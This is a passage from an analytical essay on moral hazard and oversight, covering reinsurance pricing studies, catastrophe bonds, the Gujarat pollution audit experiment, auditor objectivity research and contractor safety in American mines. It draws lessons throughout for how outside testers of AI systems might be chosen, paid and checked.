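The insurer also chooses how much care to take. Without monitoring, the best premium in the first year follows Holmstrom's condition, with the insurer's final wealth in place of a wage:

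1/u′(wealth) = λ + μ · hₐ/h

Here h is the probability of a given loss and hₐ the rate at which it changes with care. The model assumes that larger losses are stronger evidence of carelessness, so the right side falls as L rises. The left side must fall too, so the insurer has to end up poorer after a larger loss. Below the retention, the insurer pays the loss itself, so it ends up poorer even if the premium stays constant. Above the retention, the reinsurer pays, and only a higher premium can make the insurer poorer. Retrospective rating therefore applies to losses above the retention.

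In the second year, the first year's losses can affect the insurer's wealth only through the new premium. The reinsurer has to raise that premium after large first-year losses, even if those losses stayed within the retention. The model also predicts that the premium will respond more to past losses when the insurer passes on more of its losses. Doherty and Smetters call this stronger response "direct price control" and use it as their main test for loss-sensitive premiums.

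Monitoring costs the reinsurer a fixed sum per contract and gives it a signal of the insurer's care. If monitoring is cheap and the signal is informative, the reinsurer pays for it and relies less on premiums, consistent with the informativeness principle. With a perfect signal, the retention could be zero. If monitoring costs too much, the reinsurer relies on premiums alone.

The model assumes that monitoring is cheap within a group and expensive between non-affiliated companies. Doherty and Smetters had no data on what either kind of reinsurer spends on monitoring, so a result consistent with the model is only indirect evidence about its cost.

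### Turning company accounts into a test

The panel data follow the same 462 American property-liability insurers each year from 1988 to 1995, giving 3,696 yearly observations. Doherty and Smetters combined accounts through 1992 from the rating firm A.M. Best with accounts from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' body. They kept only established insurers with more than $5 million in yearly premiums. Because the regression also uses figures from two years earlier, it can try to explain prices for at most six of the eight years, or 2,772 observations.

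The accounts contain no contracts, so nobody can read off the retention, the rule for adjusting the premium or the reinsurer's right to inspect files. Doherty and Smetters measured the price of reinsurance as the premium an insurer paid per dollar of losses that its reinsurer covered. To explain this price they used two figures from the previous year. X is the premium the insurer collected from its own policyholders per dollar of their losses, and R is the share of those losses that reinsurers covered. In simplified notation, the regression is

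price = constant + b·X·R + c·X + d·R + controls.

For example, a hypothetical insurer collected $150 million from policyholders last year. The policyholders had $100 million of losses, and reinsurers covered $40 million of that, so X is 1.5 and R is 0.4. This year the insurer pays $50 million for reinsurance and recovers $40 million, so the price is 1.25.

The coefficient b stands for direct price control. Heavy losses in the previous year make X small. If reinsurers penalize losses, the price should rise as X falls, and rise more for insurers that pass on a larger share. Together, these effects make b negative, and the model predicts a more negative b for non-affiliates.

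Experience rating in general should appear in c, but Doherty and Smetters made no prediction about its sign. For a single insurer, a bad year should raise the next year's price, which would make c negative. Differences between insurers have the opposite effect on c, because a company with a risky book of business charges its customers more per dollar of losses and also pays more for reinsurance. Most of the variation in the data is between insurers.

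The coefficient d is the measure of monitoring, and it requires the longest chain of inference. A reinsurer that monitors will pass on the cost in its premium, and its monitoring will reduce losses. Both effects raise the premium per dollar of losses, and a reinsurer has more reason to monitor when it covers a larger share of losses. A positive d should therefore indicate monitoring, especially among affiliates. In this study, "monitoring" is the share of last year's losses that reinsurers covered. Doherty and Smetters used last year's share because this year's reinsured losses are already part of the price, and using them on both sides of the equation would create a false correlation.

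The controls are an earlier value of X, the insurer's assets and net premiums, the interest rate and whether the insurer is a mutual or a stock company. Retrospective rating does not appear. The accounts give one total for the premiums paid in a year, which does not separate an opening payment from a later adjustment.

### Affiliates and non-affiliates compared

The coefficients below come from the 2002 working paper, not the 2005 article in the *Journal of Risk and Insurance*. The number in brackets is the t-statistic, the coefficient divided by its standard error. Chance alone seldom produces a t-statistic beyond about 2 in either direction.

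| Line of insurance | Price control, affiliates | Price control, non-affiliates | Monitoring, affiliates | Monitoring, non-affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | −2.34 (−7.97) | −1.73 (−4.16) | 13.76 (7.10) | 2.00 (1.02) |
| Product and general liability | −2.95 (−5.47) | −0.66 (−2.18) | 13.98 (5.27) | 0.48 (1.76) |
| All lines together | −0.90 (−2.40) | −2.26 (−11.50) | 2.44 (0.87) | 1.25 (1.28) |

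Doherty and Smetters concluded that affiliates mainly use monitoring and that non-affiliates rely almost exclusively on prices. The monitoring coefficients fit this conclusion in homeowners and liability insurance, where they are large and significant for affiliates but not for non-affiliates. For all lines combined, the affiliates' monitoring coefficient is far from significant, although Doherty and Smetters wrote that the same pattern emerges in every pair of tables.

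The price-control columns are a bigger problem. In homeowners and liability insurance, price control is stronger among affiliates, the reverse of the prediction. According to the text, the homeowners coefficient for non-affiliates is "almost twice as large as for affiliates", but in the table it is about a quarter smaller (1.73 against 2.34). Swapped columns would not explain the discrepancy, because 2.34 is only 1.35 times 1.73.

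According to a footnote, the difference in price control is statistically significant in every line. The t-statistics allow a rough check if affiliates and non-affiliates are treated as separate samples. The gap in homeowners insurance is only 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. In liability insurance it is 3.7 standard errors, but price control is stronger among affiliates, contrary to the prediction. The gap is clear and in the predicted direction only for all lines together, at 3.2 standard errors. That regression covers the most business but mixes very different kinds of insurance, so it is not obviously the most reliable.

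The tables also contain obvious slips, such as a t-statistic of −0.14 marked with the asterisk that denotes significance at the 5 per cent level.

In their working paper's abstract, Doherty and Smetters reported "little use of price controls" among affiliates. In the 2005 journal abstract, they replaced that phrase with "extensive use of monitoring". The later wording is closer to the 2002 table, where price control among affiliates is significant in all three lines.

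X and R each appear in two terms, so the effect of last year's X on the price is c + b·R, not b alone. In homeowners insurance c is 2.84 for affiliates and 1.78 for non-affiliates, so the total effect for an insurer that passes on 40 per cent of its losses is about +1.9 or +1.1 respectively. It is positive in the other lines too. Insurers with heavier losses last year therefore paid less for each dollar of reinsured losses, which is the opposite of a penalty. Doherty and Smetters attribute this to differences between companies. Their evidence for price control is that the relation weakens as insurers pass on more of their losses. Among non-affiliates in all lines, it becomes a penalty only for insurers that pass on more than about 87 per cent.

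The same step makes the monitoring result look more consistent. The effect of R on the price is d + b·X. When X is 1.5, it is about +10.3 for affiliates and −0.6 for non-affiliates in homeowners insurance, +9.6 and −0.5 in liability, and +1.1 and −2.1 in all lines together. In all three cases, insurers that passed on more of their losses paid a higher price if they bought reinsurance inside their group and a lower price if they bought it outside. The published figures do not show how precise these sums are. Affiliates and non-affiliates seem to price reinsurance differently, but this does not establish that monitoring is the cause.

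### Other reasons for high prices inside a group

Doherty and Smetters infer monitoring from prices, and they acknowledge that this works only if competition sets those prices. That assumption is reasonable when the insurer and reinsurer are unaffiliated, but much weaker when one owner controls both. The study's evidence of monitoring comes from these affiliated companies.

Companies in a group often reinsure each other to move capital. A group may create a separate insurer for each state because of taxes or regulation, and then need to spread risk and money among them. It may also keep hurricane business in one subsidiary so that hurricane losses do not damage the others. If the group wants to take money out of a subsidiary, it can have that subsidiary buy a lot of reinsurance from an affiliate at a high price. This would produce a positive d even if nobody monitored claims.

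Pooling can also distort the share of losses reinsured. Suppose two sister companies each collect $100 million in premiums. One passes all its business to the other, which combines it with its own and passes half of the total back. The accounts show the first company reinsuring 100 per cent of its losses, although it carries about as much risk as before. Doherty and Smetters describe no correction for such pools.

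The size of the monitoring coefficient is another reason for doubt. For an affiliated homeowners insurer with an X of 1.5, passing on ten percentage points more of its losses goes with a price about $1 higher per dollar of losses, so a price of $1.50 would become about $2.50. Monitoring inside a group is supposed to be cheap, so most of that rise would have to come from lower losses. If the premium stayed the same, losses would have to fall by about 40 per cent, which is a lot to expect from better supervision. The measure of price is also unstable. An insurer that pays $1 million and recovers $50,000 in a year with few losses has a price of 20, and a few such years can change the coefficients substantially.

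Common ownership could also lead to more careful work without any monitoring. When the insurer and the reinsurer belong to the same parent, the parent bears the loss whichever of them pays, and it gains nothing if its subsidiary handles claims carelessly. Members of an in-house AI safety team, by contrast, work for the developer but do not own it, apart from any shares they hold, and they lose far less from a failure than the company does. Even a well-established result about affiliated insurers would therefore apply only partly to employees.

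### Comparing an insurer with itself

The study mostly compares insurers with each other. A company that insures houses on the Florida coast may use more reinsurance, have more volatile losses and pay more for cover than one that insures farms in Iowa, regardless of how careful either company is. The usual remedy is to include a fixed effect for each company, which removes the influence of its permanent features by comparing it only with itself in other years. Doherty and Smetters wrote that they had too few observations per company to include these effects.

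Later results suggest that the omission matters. *Empirical study of adverse selection and moral hazard in the reinsurance market* (Wen, Chen and Wu, 2015) covers 338 American insurers from 1990 to 2006. Its statistical tests strongly rejected a regression that pools all companies and favoured one with fixed effects. The regressions explain how much reinsurance insurers buy, not its price, so the tests do not prove the earlier price coefficients wrong. But the two studies use similar accounts from the same industry, and permanent differences between insurers are likely to affect prices too.

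The most useful insurers for the comparison would be those that bought reinsurance from both affiliated and non-affiliated reinsurers in the same year, since the same underwriters and claims staff would be working under both contracts. Doherty and Smetters dropped these insurers, which they describe as few, because the accounts combine losses reinsured inside and outside the group.

Hurricane Andrew, which struck in August 1992, in the middle of the period, also makes the premiums harder to interpret. By one index of insured losses, in 1994 dollars, it cost $17.3 billion, compared with $630 million for Hurricane Camille, a category five storm, in 1969. Reinsurers that have just lost much of their capital may raise prices for everybody, so a higher premium after heavy losses can reflect a shortage of cover rather than an attempt to make the insurer more careful. The interest rate is the only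 control for conditions common to all insurers in a given year.

### Later tests and the case for retention

Doherty and Smetters looked for the instruments that reinsurers use to control moral hazard. *Testing for moral hazard in reinsurance markets* (*Managerial Finance*, 2013) looked instead for the moral hazard that remains despite those instruments, covering 1995 to 2000. It examined reinsurance inside and outside insurance groups together, using both a fixed-effects model and matching, which pairs similar cases. Little moral hazard remained in car liability or product liability reinsurance, though some might have remained in homeowners reinsurance.

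This is compatible with Doherty and Smetters, because a reinsurer may face a serious temptation problem and control it so well that an outsider sees no sign of it in the losses. The studies disagree about what controls the problem. The 2013 study found that retention limits worked, while experience rating and long-term relationships were either not used or not effective. Doherty and Smetters could not test retention directly, because the accounts do not record it.

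Retention has an advantage over a premium that changes next year, because the insurer pays at once and cannot avoid paying by moving to another reinsurer. Holmstrom's theory also favours a deductible when care affects how often accidents happen but not how bad they are.

The evidence is less settled than one abstract suggests. Zhiqiang Yan, who wrote the 2013 study, had used American data for the same years in his 2009 dissertation, *Reinsurance Contracting with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*. The dissertation reported moral hazard in product liability reinsurance but not in the other two lines. It also reported residual moral hazard in reinsurance as a whole, but not in any of the three lines separately. The 2013 study instead suggested moral hazard in homeowners reinsurance. Because the two studies cover the same six years but point to different lines, their results probably depend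 a good deal on the statistical method.

Yan and Hong (2015), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Reinsurance Markets*, ran a simpler test on the same years, checking whether insurers with more cover turned out to have higher losses. They found this pattern in car liability and homeowners reinsurance but not in product liability. They also found that reinsurers widely use retention limits and that long-term relationships are rare or ineffective. The paper shares an author and a period with the 2013 study, so it is not independent confirmation.

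Adverse selection, as well as moral hazard, can explain why insurers with more reinsurance have higher losses. An insurer may know before signing that its risks are high and buy more reinsurance because of them. The distinction matters when choosing an oversight method, because better supervision after signing doesn't correct a bad choice of partner. An AI developer that hires a weak testing firm has the same problem, even if the firm works hard.

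Wen (2010), in *Essays on Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard in Insurance Market*, criticized Doherty and Smetters for ignoring adverse selection and added it to their model, with separate signals for the insurer's type and effort and a cap on what the reinsurer pays. In data from 1992 to 2006, Wen found adverse selection even within groups, and no evidence of moral hazard. By 2015, Wen and colleagues reported mixed evidence of moral hazard. They also found that, among insurers that belonged to a group, those with weaker financial ratings bought more reinsurance from outsiders but not from their own affiliates. Adverse selection therefore appeared only outside the group, as one would expect if a group knows its own members well.

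The studies differ in how they use the share of last year's losses that reinsurers covered. Doherty and Smetters treat it as a sign of monitoring when it goes with a higher price, while Wen and colleagues treat it as a sign of moral hazard when it goes with larger purchases of reinsurance. It could also go with larger purchases just because insurers keep similar contracts from year to year. None of the studies observed a reinsurer inspecting an insurer's work.

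Using British data, Wen, Adams and Diacon found in 2006 that insurers and reinsurers in the same group still had unequal information, with moral hazard in some lines. Prices that depended on claims reduced the problem among non-affiliated companies, which agrees with Doherty and Smetters. But the result within groups suggests that affiliation does not by itself solve the information problem.

On the choice between instruments, these studies support at most the claims that loss-sensitive terms can work between unaffiliated parties and that retention has better evidence than adjustments to later premiums. The claim that affiliates monitor instead is plausible, but it rests on indirect measures.

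### Payments that do not depend on the insurer's own losses

Besides adjusting the premium, a reinsurer that cannot monitor an insurer can base its payment on something the insurer does not control. Since the 1990s, insurers have bought this kind of cover from investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money and earn interest on it, but lose some or all of it to the insurer if a defined event occurs. The rule that defines the event is called the trigger.

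| Trigger | What determines the payment |
|---|---|
| Indemnity | The insurer's own losses, as in ordinary reinsurance |
| Index | Total losses across many insurers |
| Parametric | A physical measurement, such as the strength and location of an earthquake |
| Modelled loss | A computer simulation that uses measurements of the actual event |

Suppose a parametric bond pays $50 million if an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more strikes within 100 kilometres of Tokyo. After such an earthquake, a careful insurer has $40 million of claims and a careless one has $60 million. Each receives $50 million, so the careful insurer keeps the full benefit of its care. Nobody has to inspect its claims files, and *Catastrophe Index-Linked Securities and Reinsurance as Substitutes* lists lower transaction costs among the attractions of these securities.

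The drawback is that the payment may not match the loss, which insurers call basis risk. An earthquake of magnitude 6.9 directly under the city could cost the insurer $80 million and trigger no payment. With an index trigger, basis risk shrinks as the insurer's business becomes more like the market's, and Doherty and Smetters cite work from 1999 that found it was typically very small. They suggest that moral hazard in ordinary reinsurance helps explain why insurers began to use these securities.

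An index or parametric trigger preserves an insurer's incentive to be careful only because the insurer still bears its own losses. A testing firm that bears almost none of the harm from an AI failure would gain no such incentive from a trigger it cannot control.

Indemnity triggers have no basis risk of this kind, but they bring back the original temptation to take less care. Götze and Gürtler (2020), in *Risk transfer and moral hazard*, tested whether insurers give in to it by combining American insurers' accounts with records of the catastrophe bonds each had sponsored. They measured care by what insurers spend on handling claims, specifically the costs of defending and containing claims in each state, according to their summary of the work (Götze and Gürtler, 2018). This is a more direct measure than the price of reinsurance, though it is still not an observation of effort.

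Insurers with indemnity bonds showed moral hazard before a catastrophe but not after one. Once an event had triggered the bond, they tended to spend more on handling claims, whereas Doherty and Smetters had been concerned that insurers overwhelmed by claims would spend less. The moral hazard before a catastrophe was stronger for bonds with higher expected losses and varied with the insurer's size. It persisted when Götze and Gürtler controlled for unobserved differences between companies, which Doherty and Smetters could not do.

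Investors do not seem to charge for the risk consistently. Most earlier studies had found no sign of it in bond prices, and Götze and Gürtler suggest that it is hard to price because it depends on the sponsor's size and market share. The study does not compare affiliates with non-affiliates, so it cannot show who should use monitoring. It does support retention, because sponsors had more reason to contain losses when they kept a share of every loss the bond covered. This "vertical" retention differs from an ordinary deductible, under which the sponsor has no further stake once its losses pass a fixed sum.

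A retention, the part of a loss that the insured party bears, can also cost more than the carelessness it prevents. In household insurance, Jung, of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that moral hazard adds little cost, but that the contract terms meant to control it leave policyholders exposed to about 29 per cent of expected losses. This exposure is greatest for households with low credit scores and for the properties most at risk of extreme damage. A retention therefore suits a large insurer better than a household with few savings or a testing organisation that may be unable to pay damages.

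## Experiments with auditors: who selects them, who pays and who checks

A testing organisation with few assets can't pay for the harm that follows a missed danger, so it needs another reason to be careful. Duflo and colleagues tried several incentives on the firms that audit industrial pollution in Gujarat, all of which could take effect before any loss occurred.

### Auditors who depended on the plants

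The High Court of Gujarat set up the audits in 1996 because the state's inspections seemed unable to enforce pollution limits. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire an audit firm each year. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney, and sent their report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

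Each plant picked its own auditor and could shop around for a favorable report at a low price. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. The rules were otherwise strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. A plant that filed no audit risked closure.

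To check the accuracy of these audits, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat some of the measurements without warning. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, with 73 per cent between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found only 19 per cent in that band and 59 per cent above the limit.

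The engineers did not find the cluster just below the limit that the auditors had reported. They would have found it if plants had cleaned up only as much as the law demanded, or if a lenient regulator had set the limit where most plants already were. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. Making a clean plant look dirtier does not help the client, so these errors suggest that bias was not the only problem and that some auditors wrote down a safe number to save the cost of measuring.

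### The new rules

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that fell under this part of the audit scheme. A lottery assigned 233 of them to new rules, and the other 240 stayed under the old ones.

The researchers randomly assigned each of the 233 plants an auditor that the plant could not dismiss. They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover an average audit and leave a modest profit. Engineers then repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers ranked the auditors by how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

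Rechecking 20 per cent of readings puts a firm that invents many of them at high risk of a recheck. If a firm invents its figures at ten plants, and each plant has an independent 20 per cent chance of a recheck, the engineers have a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent, chance of visiting at least one of them. At the same rate, a safety team that writes one report a year has only a 20 per cent chance of a recheck that year.

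Nine audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The researchers could therefore compare the same firm's reports under the old and new rules.

### More honest readings, and less pollution at the dirtiest plants

Near the end of the second year, the engineers repeated measurements at a sample of plants from both groups.

| Result | Old rules | New rules |
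|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: gap between the share of readings that auditors put within the limit and the share that engineers did | 28.8 percentage points | 5.4 percentage points |
| Chimney particles: auditors' readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Chimney particles: engineers' readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, the auditors reported about 85 per cent of readings within the limit, while the engineers found about 56 per cent. The new rules closed roughly four-fifths of that gap, an improvement of 23 percentage points. About three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year, and adjusting for this reduced the improvement to 19 points. Auditors still reported some false readings under the new rules, placing far too many plants just below the limit for chimney particles.

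Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining the scheme. A comparison of these firms' readings with the engineers' also suggested an improvement, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was indistinguishable from zero.

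This result is less secure than the one about honest reporting. A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings shrinks the difference to 0.11 standard deviations, which is borderline significant statistically. Duflo and colleagues argue for keeping the extreme readings because those plants had a record of violations.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, apparently because the plants that cleaned up had been so far above the limit that they remained above it. These plants were also the most likely to be punished if an auditor reported honestly. When a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. At more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 per cent. Plants seem to have changed their behaviour in response to accurate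 information only where the regulator was likely to act on it.

The researchers tentatively estimate the cost of the new rules at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive, partly because the cleanup cost includes only equipment.

### What the design can and cannot separate

The lottery assigned the new rules as a package, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or rechecks mattered most. The sample was too small to test each rule separately, and the researchers doubted that some of them would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditor, a flat fee from a central fund would not stop them looking for a lenient one. If auditors got a higher fee without rechecks, they could still invent readings.

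The researchers' cost estimates support this second point. Proper measurement added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old price. On average, an auditor would have earned more by taking the new fee and measuring nothing. The rechecks carried no stated penalty in the first year, so auditors who did the work may have feared losing their certificates or their place in the scheme. In the second year, the gap between the highest and lowest pay was 17,500 rupees, still less than the cost of measuring, so the bonus is unlikely to have been their only motive.

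The bonus for accuracy started a year after the other changes, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling from season to season, but it rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old rules when the bonus began. The jump is consistent with auditors becoming more honest, but the lottery did not determine when the bonus began, and something else may have changed at the same time. For most of the period, the researchers also had no rechecks at plants under the old rules, so they measured a change in reported pollution, not accuracy directly.

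The first year gives better evidence on the rest of the package. Auditors under the new rules reported more pollution than those under the old ones from the first season, before anyone had offered them a bonus, so random assignment, central payment and rechecks together had an effect without pay for results.

There is also tentative evidence that rechecks improved accuracy by themselves. When engineers first began rechecking plants under the old rules, audit firms whose clients had just been rechecked became more accurate at other plants under those rules, presumably because they realised that those readings might be checked too.

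Evidence from other fields suggests that who pays and the chance of being checked both matter. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

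However, more monitoring is not always worth the money. In a companion experiment, the regulator inspected some plants more often. According to a summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, this was a costly way to cut pollution because the regulator had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

Gujarat later adopted much of the package. 3ie (2019), a nonprofit that helped pay for the experiment, reports that the regulator's leaders approved random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. The new guidelines contain only some of the changes the researchers tested, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, and 3ie does not list the accuracy bonus among those adopted.

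The experiment compared its reforms with an audit system that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all already agreed was unreliable. Reforming a market in which auditors already have a reputation to protect would probably bring a smaller gain. Even in Gujarat, the researchers found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, but too few plants wanted accurate audits for this to keep auditors honest.

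### Insiders and outsiders in the laboratory

All the auditors in Gujarat were outsiders, so the experiment did not test whether employees would have been more honest. Brody, Haynes and White (2014), in *The impact of audit reforms on objectivity*, compared the two groups on a simpler task. They asked internal auditors, who work for the company they audit, and external auditors to judge how likely it was that a company's inventory had become obsolete. Some participants advised the buyer in an acquisition, and others advised the seller.

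A buyer wants the inventory to look obsolete so that it can negotiate a lower price, and a seller wants the opposite. Accountants on both sides assess the same inventory, so a difference between the two sets of answers measures how far accountants favour the party they work for, but not whether their answers are right.

Internal auditors thought the inventory was more likely to be obsolete when they advised the buyer, while external auditors gave similar answers for both sides. Nine years later, Bailey, Brody and colleagues (2023) found the same split with a similar task in *The objectivity of accounting professionals based in India*. Internal auditors in India were more likely to recommend writing down the inventory's value when they worked for the buyer. Tax professionals were as consistent as the external auditors, so experience of auditing other companies may not be what kept people objective.

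These results seem to favour outsiders, but the auditors who invented the readings in Gujarat were outsiders too. The results probably differ because participants in a laboratory have no real client to lose, whereas a Gujarat auditor who reported a violation could lose next year's fee, and perhaps other clients who heard about it. An outside firm may therefore start out less biased towards the client than an employee would be, but still give in once the client can choose a more agreeable firm.

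The laboratory studies also compare people in different occupations, and those who choose internal auditing may differ from other accountants in ways unrelated to their employer. So the studies can't show whether moving a company's internal audit to an outside firm would remove the bias.

An AI safety team's bias toward the answer the company wants matters most when a finding depends on judgment. Suppose a model completes 11 of the 20 steps in a simulated attack, and the testers must decide whether a moderately skilled attacker could finish the rest. An employee who knows that a launch depends on the answer may sincerely conclude that the attacker could not. A manager who inspected the logs would miss this bias, because the tests themselves were run properly. It would help more to show the same transcripts to reviewers who don't know which model produced them or which answer the company wants.

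### Confidence in outsiders

People who rely on an auditor's work also tend to prefer outsiders. Mustapha and Lee (2020) sent questionnaires to 100 external auditors in the Klang Valley, the region around Kuala Lumpur. The answers indicated that external auditors would rely significantly more on a company's internal audit work if an outside firm had done it.

In 1999, Lowe, Geiger and Pany studied how lenders respond when an accounting firm does a client's internal audit work and also audits the client's accounts. According to the Journal of Accountancy, lenders were most confident in the auditor's independence, and approved loans most often, when the firm used different staff for the two jobs.

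Both studies measure trust in the work, which can differ a good deal from its quality. The Gujarat audits also came from outside firms, but the regulator had learned to ignore them. Readers of an unreliable AI safety report have less chance to learn that it is unreliable, because they rarely see a second measurement. A developer can therefore gain credibility by hiring outsiders even if it picks the most lenient ones. An organisation that both works for a developer and assesses it for the public could use separate staff for each role, but its managers would still depend on the developer's fees.

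### Repeating an AI safety test

An auditor in Gujarat examines a plant for the regulator, so the closest counterpart in AI is an outside assessor. Random assignment and central payment suit that role because they stop the developer from rewarding a favorable report. They suit a contracted safety team less well, since a developer that buys testing for its own use needs to choose its supplier. Rechecks could be used for both outside assessors and contracted teams.

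Repeat checks are easy to carry out at a factory. The engineers return to the same outlet with the same kind of instruments, and taking and analysing the samples for one audit costs about 20,000 rupees, or $400. A working attack on a safeguard, or a score on a fixed set of problems, is nearly as easy to check if the developer has kept the version of the model and its safeguards that was tested.

A missed capability is harder to check because the first team has left no reading to repeat. A second team must search from scratch, and it may fail for the same reasons. Suppose a careful team finds a certain dangerous ability 70 per cent of the time and a careless team finds it 20 per cent of the time. If the first team misses the ability and the second finds it, the developer has weak grounds for withholding the first team's fee, because a careless team is only about 2.7 times as likely as a careful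 one to miss it (80 per cent against 30 per cent). If the second team also finds nothing, the developer still can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or both teams missed it.

One remedy is to plant problems for testers to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a contract that the economist David Rahman proposed in 2012, in which the principal secretly changes something at random and watches whether the agent reports it. In Gujarat, rechecks were a good substitute because pollution varies on its own. For AI, Rahman's original idea may work better. A developer could train hidden weaknesses into copies of a model and give them to testers mixed in with ordinary versions.

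With five planted weaknesses, each as hard to find as the ability in the example and independent of the others, a careless team would find at most one about 74 per cent of the time, and a careful team only 3 per cent of the time. A result this poor is therefore about 24 times as likely from a careless team, and the developer gets this evidence within weeks, without any harm to the public.

Planted weaknesses also have limits. Testers who learn to recognise them may work hard only on the copies that contain them. The developer can plant only dangers it already knows how to create, so a good result is weak evidence that the team would notice an unfamiliar one. If the public is the principal, someone other than the developer must know where the weaknesses are, or the developer could tell a favoured assessor.

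Random assignment also needs a large enough market. Between 34 and 42 audit firms took part in Gujarat each year, and they had hundreds of possible clients. If only three firms can test an advanced AI model, and only a few developers build such models, each firm will expect to deal with the same developers again, whoever makes the assignments. It may then be lenient with a developer in order to win contracted work from it later. A rule that bars assessors from selling other services to the companies they assess would address this, but it would also make the work less attractive to the few firms that can do it.

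Assessors also need time to learn a developer's systems. For complicated audits of this kind, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year, so that they don't have to start again with each new client. A longer assignment also gives assessors more time to become friendly with the people they examine, which makes rechecks by a separate organisation more important. However, the researchers warned that the results in Gujarat might weaken over time if the engineers who did the rechecks began to collude with the auditors, and the two-year experiment was too short to find out.

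## Employees, contractors and franchisees: comparisons from other industries

In several industries, employees and outsiders do similar work, and regulators record the accidents and violations of both. Unlike the laboratory studies of auditors, these records cover real jobs for real clients. But companies decide which jobs to give to outsiders, so a difference between the two groups may come from the jobs rather than the contract.

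### Contractors in American mines

Under American mining regulations, the operator is the company that controls a mine. Operators employ most miners directly and hire contractors for work such as sinking shafts, repairing complicated equipment and securing areas where the roof has fallen in. Operators and contractors both report accidents to the Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal regulator.

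Barrett's *A Review of Independent Contractor Fatality Data from 1983 through 1990* found consistently higher death rates among contractors' workers. In 1988 they made up 9.9 per cent of the workforce but nearly 23 per cent of the deaths. *Mining Occupational Fatalities and Injuries, 2007*, a table from the CDC, the US public health agency, gives both deaths and injuries for that year.

| Rate in 2007 | Operators' workers | Contractors' workers |
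|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100,000 full-time workers | 19.7 | 31.3 |
| – underground | 42.1 | 99.9 |
| – surface | 13.8 | 24.8 |
| Injuries costing working time, per 100 full-time workers | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| – underground | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| – surface | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Overall, contractors' workers were 1.6 times as likely to die at work as operators' employees. The gap is wider within each location, at 2.4 times underground and 1.8 times on the surface. This is possible because contractors did only about 9 per cent of their work underground, where mining is most dangerous, compared with 21 per cent for operators. The underground figure for contractors is based on five deaths, so one or two fewer would have changed it a lot.

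Injuries show the opposite pattern, with a rate 37 per cent lower among contractors' workers. Contractors may do work that carries a higher risk of death but a lower risk of injury. Or they may underreport injuries, which are much easier to leave out than deaths. If so, a client who judged contractors by their injury records would reward underreporting.

*Factors Associated With Fatal Mining Injuries Among Contractors and Operators* (Muzaffar, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) analysed 157,410 incidents from 1998 to 2007, of which 699 were fatal. The odds that an incident was fatal were 2.8 times as high for contractors' workers as for mine operators' workers. This figure compares deaths with reported incidents, not with hours worked, so any missing reports of contractors' injuries inflate it. A similar calculation from the 2007 table gives about 2.6, but only part of that comes from extra deaths.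 Contractors' workers had 1.6 times as many deaths per person, and the ratio is multiplied by another 1.6 because they had fewer recorded injuries.

Differences in experience could produce this gap. The contractors' workers in these incidents had spent an average of 1.6 years at the mine, compared with 7.5 years for the operators' workers, and each extra year at the mine was associated with about 4 per cent lower odds that an incident was fatal. Contractor status still predicted deaths after Muzaffar and colleagues adjusted for experience and for long working days. However, their model did not adjust for workers' jobs, which also differed. Truck drivers were the largest group among the contractors' workers who died, while supervisors were the largest among the operators'.

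It isn't clear that anyone should adjust for experience at the mine. A contractor's crew moves between sites, so its members are often new to the one where they are working. If being new makes the work dangerous, then inexperience is one way contracting causes deaths, and adjusting for it hides part of the effect. An operator choosing between a contractor and its own staff would want the full difference, while the adjusted one would suit a researcher asking whether contractors' workers are less careful.

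The injury gap also changes over time. Pappas and Mark (2011), in *A Deeper Look at Contractor Injuries in Underground Coal Mines*, tracked injuries per hour worked from 1983 to 2009. Contractors' rates were clearly higher than operators' from about 1997 to 2003, in some years by more than 35 per cent, but then fell, and by 2008 they were lower. They fell in a decade when the number of contractors' workers nearly doubled, so contracting alone cannot explain the earlier gap. Pappas and Mark suggest that a wave of retirements and a coal boom had brought many inexperienced people into the mines, often through contractors.

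They also mention that mining companies often watch how a contractor's workers perform before offering them permanent jobs. If the companies hire the careful workers, the contractors keep the rest, and contractors' records look worse even if working under contract doesn't make anyone less careful.

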